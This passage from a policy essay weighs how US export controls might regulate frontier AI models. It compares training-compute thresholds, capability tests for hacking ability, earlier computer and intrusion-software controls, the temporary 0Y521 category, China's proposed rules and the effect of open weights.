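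The assumed rate is realistic. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had been halving about every eight months, or falling 2.8-fold each year. The compute needed for a particular ability could fall faster or more slowly than this average.

Comparing two well-known models gives a rough check of the rate. Training takes about six operations per active parameter (a weight the model uses for a given piece of text) per token of training data. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, had 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is about a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which came out 21 months earlier. V3 matched or beat the original GPT-4 on common tests.

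Officials could lower the limit every year to keep up, but it would cover more harmless models as computing got cheaper. A fixed limit can also cover too much. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used several times 10^26 operations to train Grok 3, which was a strong model when it came out in February 2025 but did not stand out for hacking or weapons-related abilities. Arnold and Bernardo warn that a limit can cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones at the same time.

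Developers can also save compute through distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a stronger model's answers. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported training a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model on about 800,000 examples, mostly written by DeepSeek's much larger R1. The model then solved 72.6% of the problems in a hard mathematics competition, compared with 47% when DeepSeek trained the same starting model by trial and error, without R1's answers. A limit that counts only the operations used on the small model leaves out most of the computing that made its new ability possible.

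Extra computing at the time of use can also improve a model's performance substantially. In December 2024, OpenAI tested an early version of o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. The model scored 75.7% on a restricted computing budget and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. Training compute is still informative because, as Arnold and Bernardo point out, when two models get the same computing time, the one with more training tends to do better. But officials can't tell from training figures how much a model will gain from extra computing during use.

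Customers can also add to a model's abilities. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-backed group that automated most of an operation against about 30 targets in late 2025. The group used a commercially available model and built its own software around it.

Specialised models are the clearest exception to the idea that danger grows with size. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute released in February 2025, analyses and generates DNA sequences. It has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters, using about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, or about 1/45 of the limit in the AI Diffusion Rule. Its developers left viruses that infect humans out of the training data, which affects the danger but not the compute. The Biden administration's 2023 reporting rule handled specialised models better by setting a separate limit of 10^23 operations for biological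 models.

Training compute may not separate the most worrying general models from the rest either. Anthropic's Mythos 5 wrote a full attack on part of the Firefox browser ten times as often as Opus 4.8 did. Anthropic hasn't published the training compute of either model, but both could easily have exceeded a limit of 10^26 operations, and an official who knew only that would have had no reason to treat them differently.

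### Earlier controls on computers and intrusion software

US officials had a similar problem with fast computers in the 1990s. They measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. From 1996, civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia could get machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, while the limit for military buyers there was 2,000 MTOPS. In 1999 Apple advertised its new desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, as fast enough to fall under the export limits.

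President Clinton raised the civilian limit to 12,300 MTOPS that year and to 85,000 in January 2001. President Bush raised it to 190,000 a year later, 27 times the 1996 figure. Officials mostly raised the limits because faster machines had become common, which is weak evidence of what a foreign army could do with such machines. Congress's auditors complained in 2001 that the government had not adequately justified the changes.

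The auditors had also concluded in December 2000 that the system was ineffective, because a buyer could link many ordinary computers to do the work of a restricted one. The November 2026 rule addresses the modern version of this problem by counting the chips in linked data centres together. As with computer speeds, officials gave up most limits on encryption key lengths once strong products were available everywhere.

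Officials can instead control a function, but this can go wrong, as it did with intrusion software. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 41 countries then coordinated their export lists, added controls on tools for breaking into computers. Its members wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments.

The controls defined intrusion software as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and then to extract or change data or make a program run outside instructions. They covered equipment and software for creating, delivering or operating it, as well as the technology for developing it. This describes spyware well, but it also describes much of what security researchers do to show that a flaw is real.

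When BIS proposed rules to apply the controls in May 2015, it received more than 250 comments, most of them critical. Researchers said they might need a licence to explain a flaw to a foreign software company or to a colleague from another country. BIS had also proposed to refuse most licences for products that could exploit previously unknown flaws, although testers need such products to check whether a network is safe.

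BIS did not adopt the proposal, and the US government went back to its Wassenaar partners. In December 2017 they agreed to exempt information shared to report flaws or respond to attacks. The US version of the controls took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. More laboratory tests would have done little to prevent this mistake, because the definition described the dangerous tools accurately. The governments that wrote it had not found out how many defenders used the same methods.

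### A limit based on what a model can do

A capability limit for AI would need to be more specific. Suppose BIS required a licence for the weights of any model that could take full control of a browser through at least half of a set of 40 known flaws. The entry would also have to specify the test conditions. For example, it might require testers to switch off the safeguards, use a standard set of tools and allow 100 million tokens for each attempt. With a smaller token budget, the same model could fall below the limit.

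Chance would also affect the result. If a model's true success rate is 45%, and each flaw is an independent trial, the model has nearly a one-in-three chance of reaching 20 successes out of 40. A model with a true rate of 55% has about a one-in-five chance of falling short. With 400 flaws, the chance of either error drops to about one in 40, but the test costs ten times as much. Chip thresholds don't have this problem, because measuring a chip with a TPP of 4,700 again will not put it above 4,800.

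The developer could run the test first, since it has the model and the computers. But a company that wants to export has little reason to look hard for the instructions and tools that make the model perform best. CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute could check the result, and the NSA could extend the test to flaws that only the government knows about. Someone would also have to decide which updates need a new test, and whether a customer who trains the model further has made a new product. One frontier model can have thousands of modified versions, far more than any of these agencies could examine.

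China is considering criteria that would avoid some model testing. On October 16, 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on advanced AI models, among other technologies. According to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, the thresholds include 10^26 training operations, two trillion parameters and a global top-ten ranking on relevant leaderboards. The restrictions would not cover access to models over the internet.

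Officials can use a model's leaderboard rank to gauge its ability without testing it themselves, and a cutoff such as the top ten adjusts automatically as better models appear. But a model is no less dangerous after better ones push it out of the top ten. Most leaderboards also measure general usefulness, so a specialised hacking model might never appear on one.

Parameter counts have a different weakness, because many large models use only a small part of their weights at a time. Training a two-trillion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens would take only 6 × 10^24 operations if the model used 50 billion parameters for each token.

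ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that the Chinese announcement also required companies to start registering exports of the listed technologies immediately, before the ministries had settled the final rules. ChinaTalk thinks Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license. Collecting data first is sensible, but the data will describe transactions and may reveal little about what the models can do.

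### Whether a secret limit can guide exporters

The NSA's threshold for hacking ability is classified, which would be a serious drawback in an export rule. Exporters face penalties for misclassifying a product, and they can't compare their test results with a number they aren't allowed to see. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, as BIS quoted it in the AI Diffusion Rule, also calls for controls that are "transparent, predictable, and timely".

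RUSI, a British defence research institute, contrasts the American threshold with the EU's published legal powers to request information and evaluate models. The comparison is useful, but the European rules don't define how much hacking ability is too much, which is the harder question.

The government could keep the test tasks secret while BIS publishes the ability being tested, the testing conditions and the passing score. Developers could then submit a model for a yes-or-no answer. The AI Diffusion Rule's option of asking for a ruling would be a good starting point. This could work well for the few companies that train frontier models. It would be much harder for a small firm that has modified an open model, which may have no security clearance or contact at the NSA and may not know that it needs to ask.

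Exporters learn even less from private letters. The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic named two models, and other developers had to guess what it meant for theirs. Just Security urged the department to publish guidance on the threat, the steps needed to address it and how likely other models were to have the same weakness.

### The temporary 0Y521 category

BIS can publicly control something new through the 0Y521 category before working out a permanent entry for it. The category has five temporary codes, including 0D521 for software and 0E521 for technology. The law firm Arent Fox says in the subtitle of its summary, *BIS Publishes Final Regulation Creating 0Y521 ECCNs for Emerging Technologies*, that the category makes it easier for BIS to "Control First, Ponder Later".

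The Commerce Department can add an item only if the Defense and State Departments agree. The departments must find that the item gives the United States at least a "significant military or intelligence advantage", or that there are foreign policy reasons to control it. BIS then publishes a description in the Federal Register. The item drops into the least restricted class of goods on a set date, normally a year later, unless BIS renews the listing or moves the item to a permanent entry.

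BIS used the category for AI in January 2020, when it listed software for training neural networks to recognise objects in satellite and aerial images. The listing described the software by its functions, such as letting a user mark objects in an image, adjusting the images for scale and colour, and training a network to find similar objects. It set no speed or accuracy limit, so companies could tell whether their software was covered without testing it. BIS has since renewed the listing, which shows that temporary controls can last for years.

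Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use 0Y521 for frontier models once it has identified the technical parameters that concern it. This would have advantages over a private letter, because every developer could read the description and the control would expire by default. Three departments would also have to agree, whereas the letter to Anthropic went out without review by other agencies.

Officials would still have to find those parameters. Listing functions instead would repeat the mistake of 2013, because nearly every general model can read code and suggest changes to it. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* allows an item to be described by model number or more broadly. After testing one dangerous model, officials could list its weights by name for a year and use the time to write a general limit. The listing would not settle whether using a model over the internet counts as an export.

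### Which limits need tests, and what open weights change

Officials can set chip limits without testing any model, because those limits are meant to slow a rival country's AI development as a whole. If a limit is somewhat too high or too low, Chinese companies get a few more or a few fewer chips than intended. Officials still need to follow how developers use chips, as Nvidia's H20 chip showed.

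Governments can also set a training compute limit without testing models if the limit only decides which developers to contact. A developer above the limit would have to notify the government and submit its model for testing, and the results would determine whether it needed an export licence. Arnold and Bernardo favour this kind of combination. A badly set limit would then put the developer of a harmless model through some paperwork and a test. If compute alone decides the licence, a badly set limit can shut that developer out of foreign markets, or let a dangerous model be exported without anybody examining it.

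Officials should set a licence limit for hacking or biological ability only after several models have been tested, including ones they think are harmless. Otherwise they can't know whether the chosen score separates the dangerous models from the rest. They should also ask defenders and scientists how they use the same ability, because benchmarks don't measure this.

Open weights weaken every control on models. US export rules generally don't cover software and technology that are already published. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still help only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of the weights once they release them. Officials would have to act before publication, and to do that they would have to test the model first.

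Open models also limit how strict a control on closed ones can usefully be. If anyone can download a model that completes half of the browser attacks, a licence requirement for American models at that level mainly hurts American companies. Officials would have to test each leading open model and perhaps raise the limit after every major release. The UK institute estimated in July that Chinese open models were only four to seven months behind at hacking, so a limit could be out of date before BIS finished a normal round of public comments.

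If China's final controls cover the publication of weights, its strongest models may stop appearing as free downloads, and American limits would stay useful for longer. ChinaTalk notes that it is still unclear what counts as exporting a model.

Chip limits can restrict the training of new models more than the use of published ones. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up about 500 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of eight H100 chips. The 750 chips allowed under the November rule could run more than 90 copies at once.
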